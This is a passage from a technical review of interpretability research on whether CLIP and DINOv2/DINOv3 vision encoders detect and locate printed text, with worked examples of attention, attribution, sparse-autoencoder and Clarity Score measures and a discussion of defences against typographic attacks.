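Hufe and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and it reached an AUC of 1.0. This score is higher but is weaker evidence for a presence feature, because it means that every photograph with a printed name scored above every ordinary photograph, including those with watermarks. A general detector of writing would not be expected to rank all the watermarked photographs lower unless it also tracked how large or clear the text was.

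The classifier labelled many ordinary photographs as free of text although they contained real writing, which confirms the problem. It had apparently learned what the overlays looked like, an easy shortcut because the same program made them all, using three fonts (Times New Roman, Georgia and Arial). Training also rewarded it for ignoring watermarks, because the labels marked every ordinary photograph as having no text.

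Nobody trained the attention head on those labels, so it could not have learned the same shortcut. Its apparent false alarms also suggest that it detects text, because the ones Hufe and colleagues describe turned out to contain text. By contrast, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that a horse probe's false alarms mostly showed that the probe relied on context.

Part of the gap between 0.887 and 1 may therefore come from the labels. Let q be the share of ordinary photographs that contain incidental text. A perfect text detector that couldn't distinguish this text from the printed names would win only half of the comparisons between the two, so its AUC would be

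$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

This equals 0.887 when q is about 23%. Hufe and colleagues don't report how many of the photographs contain text, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from wrong labels and how much from text the head missed.

The result also covers only one head in one model, and Hufe and colleagues chose that head from 144 using similar overlays. They inspected the photographs by eye and give no counts, so we don't know how many images in the higher peak had no writing, or how many in the lower peak did. If the higher peak included a few piano keyboards or tiled floors, the interpretation would change considerably. The printed names were all in the Latin alphabet, and the test included no set of stripes, barcodes or other patterns that resemble text.

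There is some evidence that the network uses this attention. In a group of heads that carry text information, Hufe and colleagues fixed the class token's attention weight on itself at values from 0 to 1. The higher they set it, the less the printed name influenced the classification. But the same heads also carry the word's content, and the experiment measures the influence of that content. It doesn't show that any later layer uses the mere fact that text is present.

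### The size of a head's contribution

Researchers can read attention weights directly, but later layers receive only the vector that the head adds to the class token. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, measure the length of that vector and call it the firing statistic. For head i and image x it is

$$\varphi_i(x) = \left\|\left(\sum_{t} a_t^{(i)}\, v_t^{(i)}(x)\right)^{\top} W_O^{(i)}\right\|_2$$

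Here $v_t^{(i)}$ is the vector that head i computes from token t, $a_t^{(i)}$ is the class token's attention weight on t, and $W_O^{(i)}$ is the matrix that maps the weighted sum back into the class token's space. The sum includes the class token itself, so the result is usually not zero even when a head attends to no patches.

For this reason, Liu and colleagues compare each value with the head's usual behaviour. They compute the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the statistic on ordinary images without added text. The head then counts as firing on a new image if

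$$\frac{\varphi_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} > \theta$$

where θ is a threshold. If a head's contribution has an average length of 2.0 on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.4, a contribution of length 3.0 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

Taking the length discards the vector's direction, so the statistic depends less on the particular word. If "goose" makes a head add (3, 0) and "piano" makes it add (0, 3), both contributions have length 3. This helps with the first half of the strict definition but not the second, because the statistic can only be as selective as the head. A barcode that made the head add (−3, 0) would also get a 3.

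Liu and colleagues designed the statistic for a defence against typographic attacks. The defence switches off selected heads only on images where those heads fire. They do not report an AUC for separating images with text from images without it, or how often the heads fire on each, so readers have to judge how well the statistic detects text by how well the defence works. The AUCs in their appendix are for a different method, which tries to find the patches that contain text.

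Switching the heads off on every image lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 1.0 percentage point, averaged over five CLIP models. When Liu and colleagues switched off only the heads that fired, the loss was 0.2 points, and the defence kept 84% to 97% of its benefit on four sets of attacked images. The heads probably fire more often on attacked images than on ordinary photographs, because random firing would have reduced the loss and the benefit by similar proportions. Most of the reduction in the loss came from the largest model, where it fell from 3.3 points to 0.4.

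The evidence is weaker for the heads that Liu and colleagues selected by a second method. For these heads, the loss on ordinary photographs fell only from 0.4 points to 0.3. In three of the five models, their threshold was 0.25 standard deviations, which about 40% of ordinary images would exceed if the values followed a bell curve. A low threshold isn't surprising, because Liu and colleagues chose the thresholds to maximise accuracy on attacked images, with no penalty for firing on ordinary ones. But with a threshold this low, a small loss on ordinary photographs doesn't show that the heads rarely fire on them.

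Another weakness is that the calibration images come from ImageNet-100, where Hufe and colleagues found watermarks and copyright tags. Any text in these images probably raises the mean and spread of the statistic, making faint or small text harder to detect. A fairer test would calibrate each head on photographs confirmed to contain no text and report its AUC on new images.

### Do the same heads respond to plain borders?

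Another experiment by Liu and colleagues bears more directly on near misses. To find heads that process text, they shrink each image by a fifth in one dimension and print a word in the strip this leaves along one edge. They then score each head by how strongly its response depends on the strip. They repeated the procedure with other strips, including a texture, a solid rectangle and a blank border. (They also used scrambled letters, which matter more for the question of unreadable text.)

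To check each ranking, they switched off one head at a time and measured how much accuracy on attacked images improved. In ViT-H/14, a large model, this improvement correlated at 0.35 to 0.39 with the rankings from strips with letters, but at most 0.175 with those from strips without letters. So the heads they found with letters were not simply the ones that respond to anything along the edge.

In ViT-B/16, the smallest model, the correlation was 0.57 for real words and about 0.55 for blank borders and solid rectangles, so a researcher could have found much the same heads without printing any text. Liu and colleagues conclude that this model's text heads overlap with heads that attend to borders in general.

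This matters for Hufe and colleagues' result because their head also comes from a Base model. Copyright tags often sit near the edge of a photograph, sometimes in a strip of their own, so the border could explain part of the head's response to them. The border can't easily explain the response to names printed at random places inside the picture. Adding blank strips to photographs without text and measuring the head's attention again would help show how much of the response is due to borders rather than text.

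| Image | Should a presence feature respond? | Evidence in CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Printed category names in Latin letters | Yes | Hufe and colleagues' head separates them from ordinary photographs with an AUC of 0.887 |
| Watermarks and copyright tags | Yes | The same head appears to respond, judging by visual inspection |
| Lettering on a clock | Yes | Some entries of Liu and colleagues' sparse dictionaries respond; they report no comparison with clocks without numerals |
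| Blank border or solid rectangle | No | Text heads in ViT-B/16 seem to respond as well; those in ViT-H/14 seem more selective |
| Writing in several scripts | Yes | Neither paper reports a test |
| Barcodes, stripes and foliage | No | Neither paper reports a test |
| Page seen from afar | Yes, as long as it differs from plain stripes | Neither paper reports a test |

There is reasonable evidence that some CLIP heads respond to the presence of ordinary Latin text, but much weaker evidence that they respond only to text.

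### DINOv2 and DINOv3

No published test of text presence in DINOv2 or DINOv3 seems to meet the strict definition. The available studies mostly test instead whether these encoders group images by the content of the text. They do support the weaker claim that printed lettering changes the largest DINOv2 model's class token in a fairly consistent way that depends little on the word.

Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, printed text labels on photographs from ten ImageNet classes and compared how CLIP and DINOv2 group them. Each encoder gives a matrix K of similarities between the n images, and the method analyses the difference

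$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{n}\left(K_{\text{CLIP}} - K_{\text{DINOv2}}\right)$$

An eigenvector of this matrix gives each image a number, and images with large numbers form a candidate group. A large positive eigenvalue indicates a group that CLIP clusters more tightly than DINOv2 does, and a large negative one indicates the opposite. In the groups that stood out most, CLIP grouped the photographs by printed text, while DINOv2 grouped them by visual features.

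An example with four photographs shows why this says little about presence: a cat with the word "goose", a cat with "piano", a dog with "goose" and a dog with "piano". Suppose CLIP gives a similarity of 1 to photographs with the same word and 0 to the rest, while DINOv2 gives 1 to photographs of the same animal and 0 to the rest. Subtract DINOv2's similarity matrix from CLIP's and divide by four, the number of photographs. In the resulting matrix, the vector (1, −1, 1, −1), which separates the two words, has an eigenvalue of 0.5, and (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the animals, has an eigenvalue of −0.5. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1), which represents what all four photographs have in common, including the presence of text, has an eigenvalue of 0.

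Jalali and colleagues printed a label on every photograph, so their experiment couldn't show whether either encoder separates photographs with text from those without. Adding photographs without text might not fix this, because the subtraction used to compare the encoders would cancel the effect if both separated the two sets equally well.

*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) reports a similar contrast between CLIP and DINO, the model family that includes DINOv2. The study searches a large image collection for pairs with a similarity score above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. CLIP consistently grouped images by object type or by the text in them, even when their style or setting differed, while DINO put more emphasis on visual similarity. This suggests that shared text isn't enough to bring two images close together in DINO's space. Testing for presence would require a different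 comparison, such as whether two photographs with unrelated words are closer together than the same photographs without words.

Gjølbye and colleagues mention a similar result from 2025, in which Hanzhang Wang and Qingyuan Ma found that the meaning of overlaid words didn't affect DINOv2's predictions. But an encoder could register that an image contains words even if their meaning doesn't affect its predictions.

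Gjølbye and colleagues found that the part of DINOv2-G's response that all words share makes up 93% of the total. If every word moves the vector by the same distance, this share is also the average cosine similarity between the responses to two words. Printing "torch" and printing "germany" would then move the vector in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of about 0.93.

Even if clean strokes of other kinds didn't have the same effect, these responses are averages over 96 photographs, which say little about whether anyone could detect text in a single one. Suppose that text raises a photograph's value along the shared direction by δ on average. Suppose also that the values follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, both with and without text. Then

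$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the photographs vary little, with s half as large as δ, the AUC is 0.92. If they vary a lot, with s five times as large as δ, it is 0.56, which is hardly better than guessing. A shared part of 93% is compatible with either.

Gjølbye and colleagues already have most of the images needed to test which is closer to the truth. Their 299,808 images include the 96 photographs with nothing printed on them, versions with words, and versions with scrambled texture. A researcher could estimate the shared direction on half of the photographs and compute the AUC on the other half, once against the bare photographs and once against the scrambled ones.

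Gjølbye and colleagues found that the largest DINOv3 models place printed words with related meanings near each other, so these models must carry some information about printed words. This result again comes from averages over many photographs. It also concerns the content of the text, and information about content already implies that text is present, so the result isn't evidence for a separate presence feature.

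A low score on the class token wouldn't rule out a presence feature in DINOv2 either. Its training loss also applies directly to the patch tokens, and a small sign might strongly affect a few of them while barely changing the class token. A presence test could score every patch token and take the highest value.

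## Location: whether the encoder marks where the text is

Suppose the word "goose" runs along the bottom of a photograph of a cat. An encoder could represent the word's location in three senses. The patch tokens along the bottom might differ from the others in a way that a classifier can detect (local marking). Some attention heads might give those patches extra weight when they update the class token (attention to text). Or the final class token might record that the word is at the bottom of the image (recorded position).

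An encoder can give text patches different tokens from their neighbours without attending to the text. Before the first layer, a patch token is a linear function of the patch's pixels plus a position embedding, so black letters on a pale panel give different tokens from fur, even in an untrained network. But each head in the Base model computes its attention weights using only 64 numbers derived from each token's 768 entries, so some differences between text patches and their neighbours may not affect any head's attention weights.

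Attention to text doesn't imply recorded position either. Suppose that a head puts weight only on the word's patches, and that the vector it computes from patch t is $c + p_t$, where c describes the lettering and $p_t$ the position of the patch. The head then passes on

$$\sum_t a_t (c + p_t) = c\sum_t a_t + \sum_t a_t\, p_t$$

If the head's matrices discard $p_t$, the second term disappears and the class token receives the same vector wherever the word appears in the image. This would suit CLIP's training, which does little to reward recording where text is.

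### The Typographic Attention Score

Most of the work on location in CLIP concerns attention to text. Hufe and colleagues measure it with the Typographic Attention Score. Let $a_t^{(i)}(x)$ be the weight that head i gives to patch t of image x when it updates the class token, and let $m_t$ be 1 if the patch contains text and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

$$T_i = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t} m_t\, a_t^{(i)}(x)}{\sum_{t} a_t^{(i)}(x)}$$

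The fraction is the share of the head's patch attention that falls on text, and the formula adds up these shares over the images. Dividing the sum by the number of images gives an average between 0 and 1 and doesn't change the ranking of the heads.

The denominator leaves out the weight on the class token, so the score doesn't measure the total attention on the patches, which was the presence signal discussed above. A head that puts 99% of its weight on the class token and 1% on the lettering gets the highest possible score, although it copies almost nothing from the lettering.

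To compute the score, Hufe and colleagues took 10,000 photographs containing little text from Unsplash and printed text at the bottom centre of each, in the lowest two rows of patches. On a 14 by 14 grid, those rows hold 28 of the 196 patches, so a head that spreads its attention evenly puts 28/196, or about 0.14, of it there. A head that gives each of the 28 patches five times the weight of any other patch scores 140/(140 + 168), or about 0.45. The baseline for even attention depends on the size of the mask, and would be about 0.06 if the mask covered only 12 patches directly under the letters.

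Most heads in the Base model showed no such preference. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network. Their position is more informative than their number, since a bell curve would put about three of 144 heads above that threshold. The probes' accuracy on the printed name rose sharply only after the layers that contain these heads, and Hufe and colleagues found a similar correspondence in four larger models. Attention steps also raised the probes' accuracy while MLP steps tended to lower it, which fits the idea that heads carry information about the name to the class token.

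### A test in which the text never moves

A head that attends to the bottom of every photograph would score highly on this test without responding to text. Vision transformers contain signals that such a head could use. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 entries on DINOv2's tokens. Three of the entries were active across the whole dataset and indicated only whether a token was on the left, right or bottom of the image.

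The obvious control is to compute the same share on the same photographs before adding the text. Suppose a head puts 0.45 of its patch attention on the bottom two rows when the text is there. If the share without text is 0.44, the head attends to those rows whether or not they contain text, but if it is 0.14, the text accounts for most of the attention there. Hufe and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their highest-scoring head did respond to names printed at random places in the presence test, so it is unlikely to be responding only to position. But that test measured only the total attention on the patches, so it doesn't show that the attention moved with the words.

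Another solution is to move the text. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) print it in a strip along one of the image's four borders. The strip takes up a fifth of the image and appears on each border equally often. The paper came out in July 2026, and the same team's November paper on the firing statistic uses a similar layout.

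On such images, a head that always attends to the bottom fifth would put an average of 0.35 of its patch attention on the text strip, compared with 0.2 for even attention. The average is above 0.25 because the side strips overlap the bottom one at the corners. If the text were always at the bottom, the same head would score 1. A general preference for edges still raises the score under the new layout, since a head that attends evenly to all four borders and never to the middle gets 0.31. The blank-border control that Liu and colleagues added in November, described above, suggests that this edge effect is a real problem in ViT-B/16 and a much smaller one in ViT-H/14.

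### What the head passes on

An attention weight determines how much of a patch's vector a head copies, but not what the vector contains. A head could put half of its attention on the lettering and pass only the colour of the panel behind it to later layers. Liu and colleagues object to ranking heads by attention for this reason.

Both of the team's papers therefore combine the weight with the content. They start with a direction **u** in the head's own vector space, which stands for some concept. In July they drew these directions at random, and in November they took them from a learned dictionary. Let $v_j$ be the vector that the head computes from token j. The token's contribution to the concept, and the total strength of the concept in the head's output, are

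$$V_j = v_j\cdot\mathbf{u}, \qquad F = \sum_j a_j V_j$$

The attribution of token j is the rate at which F changes when the head attends slightly more to that token. The head gets its weights from raw scores $s_j$ through the softmax function, $a_j = e^{s_j}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$. Raising one raw score therefore raises that token's weight and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_j} = a_j(1-a_j), \qquad \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s_j} = -a_j a_k \quad (k\neq j)$$

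Multiplying each change by the corresponding contribution and adding them up gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = a_j(1-a_j)V_j - \sum_{k\neq j} a_j a_k V_k = a_j\left(V_j - \sum_k a_k V_k\right) = a_j\,(V_j - F)$$

So a token's attribution is its attention weight times the amount by which its contribution exceeds the head's current average. It is large only if the head attends to the token and the token carries more of the concept than average.

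The attributions always sum to zero, because $\sum_j a_j V_j$ equals F and the weights sum to one. Unless all the tokens contribute equally, at least one has a positive attribution, even in a photograph without text. A bright spot on an attribution map is therefore not evidence that the concept is present.

To get a score for text, Liu and colleagues set the negative attributions to zero. They then average the rest separately over the patches with text, giving $R_{\text{text}}$, and over the other patches, giving $R_{\text{rest}}$, and leave out the class token. The normalised Text Attribution Score is

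$$\text{nTAS} = \frac{R_{\text{text}}}{R_{\text{text}} + R_{\text{rest}}}$$

Both terms are averages per patch, so evenly spread attribution gives 0.5 regardless of how much of the image the text covers. A head's score is the mean over many directions and images.

### An example with three patches

Suppose a head gives no weight to the class token and divides its attention among a patch with lettering, a patch with the cat's face and a patch of blank wall. The table shows the attributions for two directions, A and B.

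| Patch | Attention | Contribution to A | Attribution for A | Contribution to B | Attribution for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | 0.5 | 3 | 0.35 | 1 | −0.50 |
| Cat's face | 0.3 | 0 | −0.69 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Blank wall | 0.2 | 4 | 0.34 | 1.5 | −0.10 |

For A, the total strength is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.3, so the lettering's attribution is 0.5 × (3 − 2.3) = 0.35. The average over the other two patches, with the negative value set to zero, is 0.17, so the score is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.17), or 0.67. For B, the total is 2.0, and the lettering contributes less than that, so its attribution is negative and the score is 0. The Typographic Attention Score is the same for both because the lettering gets half of the head's attention in each case.

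The blank wall can contribute this much to A because background tokens may hold information from elsewhere in the picture, as described earlier. The score counts this contribution as non-text because it is based on a token's position, not on where the token's information came from.

### What the attribution maps look like

In an example from the July paper, a direction with a score of 0.90 gave maps concentrated on the letters, while a direction unrelated to text gave diffuse maps. In November, Liu and colleagues looked at individual heads in ViT-B/16, using a picture of a boar with "cauliflower" as a neon sign and a picture of a melon with "pot" on a sticky note. In two of the heads, the attention maps were distracting, while the attribution maps highlighted the text.

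How well a head located the text varied between the two images. Head 7 of layer 10 picked out "cauliflower" but missed "pot", while head 11 of layer 11 covered "pot" accurately but only part of "cauliflower". Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that text processing is split among the heads. If so, no single head's map reliably shows where the text in an image is, although two images are too few to tell how common such misses are.

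The gradient does help to find heads that matter. A ranking of heads directly by the ratio of their attribution to text, without a dictionary, correlated with how much accuracy on attacked images improved when each head was switched off. The correlation was 0.65 in ViT-B/16 and 0.40 in ViT-H/14. Rankings based on dictionary entries did slightly worse in both models. These heads also seem to be distributed differently in models of different sizes. Liu and colleagues found them spread fairly evenly over the second half of ViT-B/16, whereas ViT-H/14 had a gap from layer 22 to layer 26.

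All of these scores rely on a mask marking the text's location for the researcher. They can show that a head draws on text patches, but not that anything downstream could identify those patches.

### Does the image summary record the position?

Hufe and colleagues come closest to testing whether the encoder marks where text is, using probes for names printed at random places. But the probes predicted only the name, so their high accuracy doesn't show whether the summary keeps the text's position.

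A direct test could divide each photograph into nine cells, print a word in one of them and train a linear probe on the class token to identify that cell. Guessing would be right 11% of the time. The probe might succeed just by detecting where something covers the photograph, so the researcher could also place scrambled texture of the same size and colour in a second cell. A probe that could find both altered cells but not tell them apart would be right half of the time. Only a score well above 50%, on new words and new photographs, would show that the class token records the position of text in particular.

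Many systems don't need the class token to record where the text is. Hufe and colleagues point out that vision-language models such as LLaVA also receive the patch tokens, which bypass a defence that acts only on the class token. Each patch token corresponds to a known square of the image, so the text can be located if each token marks whether its own square contains text.

### Patch tokens on text regions

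The evidence on whether CLIP marks the location of text is mixed. In November Liu and colleagues tried to find text patches by averaging a head's text-related dictionary entries into a single direction and scoring each patch along it. The AUC for separating text patches from the rest ranged from 0.37 to 0.65, so at its worst the method tended to rank text patches below the others. Individual entries did much better, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.92. Liu and colleagues explain that each entry is selective for particular words, so averaging them cancels out the signal.

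The result suggests that the CLIP head's vectors mark where a word is mainly by recording something about which word it is, rather than by representing location separately from content. If the head had one direction for "there is text here", whatever the text, the average would probably have been close to it.

This is weak evidence, however, because an average of directions is rarely the best single direction. A linear probe trained on labelled patches might find a general text direction that the average missed. The full patch token also contains much more than one head's contribution.

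DINOv2 and DINOv3 are trained at the patch level, which should make them more likely to mark text locally. Some indirect evidence comes from *TextDS* (Chen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which builds a text detector from DINOv3's Large model and the image encoder of SAM2, a model that outlines objects. The detector resizes each photograph to 448 by 448 pixels, which gives DINOv3 a grid of 28 by 28 patches, and takes each patch's 1,024-entry token from the last layer. Small learned layers match these tokens to SAM2's four grids, which differ in resolution. A fusion step mixes the two encoders' features within 16 shared directions and leaves the rest of DINOv3's contribution unchanged. A decoder then estimates the probability that each point is text.

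The system has only 4.9 million trainable parameters, a small fraction of the number in either encoder, and it skips the usual pretraining on large sets of synthetic text images. Chen and colleagues trained and tested it on three collections of photographs with text, the largest with 7,200 training and 1,800 test images in several scripts. They report results competitive with specialised detectors, so the two encoders together must provide most of what is needed to find text.

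It is unclear how much of this comes from DINOv3. Chen and colleagues adapted SAM2's encoder to text during training, and it supplies finer detail than DINOv3 can. Shrinking a photograph from 1,792 to 448 pixels wide reduces a line of text from 40 pixels high to 10, less than the height of one DINOv3 patch. A detector with the same decoder but without SAM2 would better test what DINOv3's patch tokens contain.

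A linear probe would be better still. Siméoni and colleagues already use one to judge DINOv3's patch tokens on other tasks. The probe assigns each part of an image to a category such as road or building. The score is the mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one category, this is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{patches correctly marked}}{\text{patches marked} + \text{patches in the category} - \text{patches correctly marked}}$$

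and mIoU is the average over categories. (The benchmarks count pixels, but the arithmetic is the same.) If 28 patches contain text and the probe marks 30, of which 20 are correct, the IoU for text is 20/(30 + 28 − 20), or 0.53. A probe that never marks any text gets an IoU of 0, however little of the photograph the text covers.

The three benchmarks that Siméoni and colleagues use for this, ADE20k, VOC12 and Cityscapes, label objects and surfaces but not text. The same procedure would work with the text boxes in COCO-Text, but it would need the same controls as a presence probe, including an untrained network as a baseline and patches of scrambled texture and blank signs among the negatives.

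### When the active patches are not where the text is

Researchers often skip the probe and look at a heat map, which colours each patch by how active a unit or dictionary entry is there. The DINOv2 study by Fel and colleagues shows that the brightest patches do not always contain what the entry responds to.

Fel and colleagues measured which of their 32,000 entries contribute most to recognising each category in ImageNet. For several categories, including rabbits, foxes and cats, the top three consistently included an entry that was active across much of the image but not on the animal. When they masked parts of the image, covering the animal made the entry inactive. The entry's heat map is therefore misleading, because it suggests "grass" or "background" when the entry depends on the animal. They call these entries "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as a kind of negation, meaning that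 this patch is not the rabbit but there is a rabbit in the picture. A simpler possibility is that background tokens hold copied information about the animal.

On a photograph with a caption in the bottom two rows of patches, a hypothetical "Elsewhere" entry for text would be active on the 168 patches above the caption and inactive on the 28 that contain it. Without the caption, it would be inactive everywhere. Its highest value over all patches would therefore correctly show whether the image contains text, but the position of that value would always be wrong. The inactive patches would still mark the caption's location, but only someone who knew what kind of entry it was would look for the location there.

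CLIP has similar entries. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of a Large CLIP model and traced each entry's activity back to the input patches that caused it. One entry, labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused that activity.

To check such tracings, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches from the original in order of importance. The entry recovered its activity faster when they added the traced patches first than when they started with the most active ones. They also inspected the first 100 entries in each layer by hand. Mismatches between the active patches and their causes were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where they affected about 14% of entries. So most heat maps in CLIP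 probably point to roughly the right place, although the inspection was subjective and the entries weren't chosen for their relation to text.

The gradient attribution described above has a milder form of the same weakness. It traces back only as far as the tokens that enter a head, and Liu and colleagues apply it in the last fifth of the network, after earlier layers have mixed information between patches. High attribution at the word's position shows that the head uses that token, but not that the token's information came from the letters in that patch.

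Moving the word from the bottom of the photograph to the top is a simple way to check any of these maps. The map tracks the word's location if the bright patches move with it. With an "Elsewhere" entry, the hole in the bright patches would move instead. Replacing the word with scrambled texture in the same place would then show whether the map responds to the text or just to the panel.

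## Text concepts found without labels: neurons, sparse dictionaries and random directions

A linear probe can only test for a category that someone has already chosen. A probe given images sorted into "text" and "no text" is trained to separate those two sets, even if the encoder groups signs with barcodes or represents handwriting and print as unrelated. Researchers can instead find recurring patterns in the encoder's vectors first, then look at which images produce them and name the patterns.

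The simplest way to find concepts without labels is to take one neuron (a single unit of the network) and sort a large image collection by how strongly each image activates it. Goh and colleagues found CLIP's multimodal neurons by studying single units. But a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A token in a Base model has only 768 entries, far fewer than the number of things a photograph can show, so the network probably represents most features as directions that combine many entries. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for these directions.

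### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder approximates a vector **x** as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes one value for each direction, and a decoder uses these values to rebuild the vector:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

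Each entry of **z** is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises using many latents. Many recent autoencoders set λ to zero and enforce sparsity through σ, which keeps the k largest values and replaces the rest with zero.

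Suppose a dictionary has six directions, k is 2, and the encoder's values for one patch are 0.2, 3.1, 0, 0.4, 1.8 and 0.1. The autoencoder keeps 3.1 and 1.8, and approximates the patch token as 3.1 times the second direction plus 1.8 times the fifth. Because it can use only two directions per patch, training favours directions that are useful on their own in many images.

Training does not show what the second direction stands for. To find out, a researcher runs the autoencoder on a large collection of images and looks at the ones with the highest values for that direction. If they show a cereal box, a gravestone and a shop sign, it is reasonable to guess that the direction stands for text.

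### A dictionary for each attention head

In their November 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues trained dictionaries on the attention heads in the last fifth of the layers of five CLIP models. Each head has its own encoder, so each latent depends on only one head, and finding a text latent also identifies a head that carries text information. A shared decoder then predicts what all the heads in the layer together add to the token. In the Base model, each head's output has 64 entries, with 16 latents per entry, giving 1,024 latents per head and 12,288 per layer, of which at most 128 are active at once.

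To find text latents, they used the normalised Text Attribution Score, described above, which measures how much a latent draws on patches with printed words. They then looked at which ordinary photographs most activated the highest-scoring latents. In ViT-B/16, these were watermarked stock images and photographs of product labels, book covers and engraved plaques, which had little in common apart from the writing. In larger models, the photographs also showed posters and the lettering on clocks. Low-scoring latents responded to much more uniform sets of images, such as mallards or film cameras.

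The text latents are more convincing because Liu and colleagues selected them with one set of images and examined them with another. The selection images had words printed in strips along the border, but the natural images that activated the latents most strongly contained writing in many other forms.

They found similar latents in the vision encoders of the vision-language models Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3. The images included menus, advertisements and a notice about a broken touch screen. One of InternVL3.5's latents also responded to keyboard keys, which suggests it tracks the form of characters.

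An ordinary dictionary of the same size, trained on all the heads together, left 17% to 23% less of the variation unexplained than the one with a separate encoder for each head. But the ordinary dictionary's latents were hard to assign to heads. The head that contributed most to a latent typically supplied only 10% to 14% of its strength, not much more than the 6% to 8% expected by chance.

### The Clarity Score

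Liu and colleagues measure the contrast between varied and uniform image sets with the Clarity Score, which other researchers developed to check whether a latent stands for a single concept. For a latent c, take the N images that activate it most and compute their CLIP vectors $u_1, \dots, u_N$, scaled to length one. The score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$\text{CS}(c) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} u_i\cdot u_j$$

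Suppose a latent's top three images all show Siamese cats, and the three pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7. The latent's Clarity Score is 0.75. If the top images were instead a cereal box, a gravestone and a clock, with pairwise similarities of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2, the score would be 0.25.

In ViT-B/16, the two text latents that Liu and colleagues show have Clarity Scores of 0.23 and 0.27, while the two object latents have 0.70 and 0.72. These examples exaggerate the typical difference because they picked the object latents from the top tenth of latents by that score.

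A low Clarity Score doesn't by itself show that a latent represents text. A latent that responds to a shoe, a lake and a piano for no discernible reason would also score about 0.25. A latent for blurred photographs or the colour red might too, if what the images show affects CLIP's output more than blur or colour does. Researchers can compute the Clarity Score without labels or printed words, but they need a second measurement, such as the attribution score, to distinguish a text latent from an incoherent one.

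Liu and colleagues averaged the scores of each head's latents and compared the two measures. In all 29 of the late layers they examined across the five models, heads with low Clarity Scores tended to have high attribution to text. Early layers showed no consistent relationship.

In ViT-B/16, the ranking of heads by low Clarity Score correlated at 0.71 with the gain in accuracy on attacked images from switching off each head, but in ViT-H/14 the correlation was only 0.40. Of the quarter of heads whose removal helped most, 83% were also in the quarter with the lowest Clarity Scores in ViT-B/16, compared with 46% in ViT-H/14. Chance would give 25% in either model. So in the larger model, many heads probably have low scores for reasons other than text.

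### Writing in general, or particular words?

The labels, book covers and plaques suggest that these latents respond to the presence of text. But with natural photographs, it is hard to tell a latent for writing in general from a latent for a particular word. For example, a latent might respond strongly to "goose" and weakly to other words. If the collection has no photograph of the word "goose", the latent's top images will show whatever other text activates it slightly, and it will look like a general text latent.

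One of the examples Liu and colleagues use to illustrate text latents points to this problem, because its images contain the similar words "Tamron" and "Tabor".

A stress test in their appendix provides better evidence. They printed words from a list of 100 on 2,500 images and looked at the ten images that most activated each text latent. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, 69% of the text latents had the same word on at least five of their ten images. In late layers of ViT-H/14, 49% to 78% did. If the printed word had no effect on the latents' activations, and the words were equally common, only about two latents in a million would have the same word on at least five images.

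Most of the text latents in these layers therefore encode the content of the text. The rest might include a presence latent, which responds to any text, but they might also respond to groups of similar words, a font or a colour. To find a presence latent, a researcher could show the same photographs with each of 100 words printed on them in turn and with no word, then look for latents that respond about equally to every word and hardly at all to the bare photographs.

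The same test exposes a weakness of the Clarity Score. Printed words strongly affect CLIP's vectors, which is why typographic attacks work. If ten unrelated photographs all contain the word "goose", CLIP's vectors for them may be similar, and a latent for that word would then get a high Clarity Score, as if it were an object latent. This is a problem for Liu and colleagues' justification of the score, which is that CLIP groups images by what they show and not by the shape of the words in them.

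To measure the damage, Liu and colleagues computed the score on images with different amounts of repeated text, then recomputed it for the same top images using DINOv2 to judge how similar the images were. The table shows how well each version ranked the heads, as a correlation with the effect of switching them off.

| Words printed on the images | ViT-B/16, CLIP similarity | ViT-B/16, DINOv2 similarity | ViT-H/14, CLIP similarity | ViT-H/14, DINOv2 similarity |
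|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| One word | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Five words | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 100 words | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

With five words, the CLIP version became nearly useless in ViT-B/16 and entirely useless in ViT-H/14. A single word did less harm, probably because it appeared on every image and so raised the similarity of every pair. The DINOv2 version kept working in every case, which fits the comparison by Jalali and colleagues. Shared words have little effect on how DINOv2 groups images, so researchers can use it to study text in CLIP.

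### Random directions inside a head

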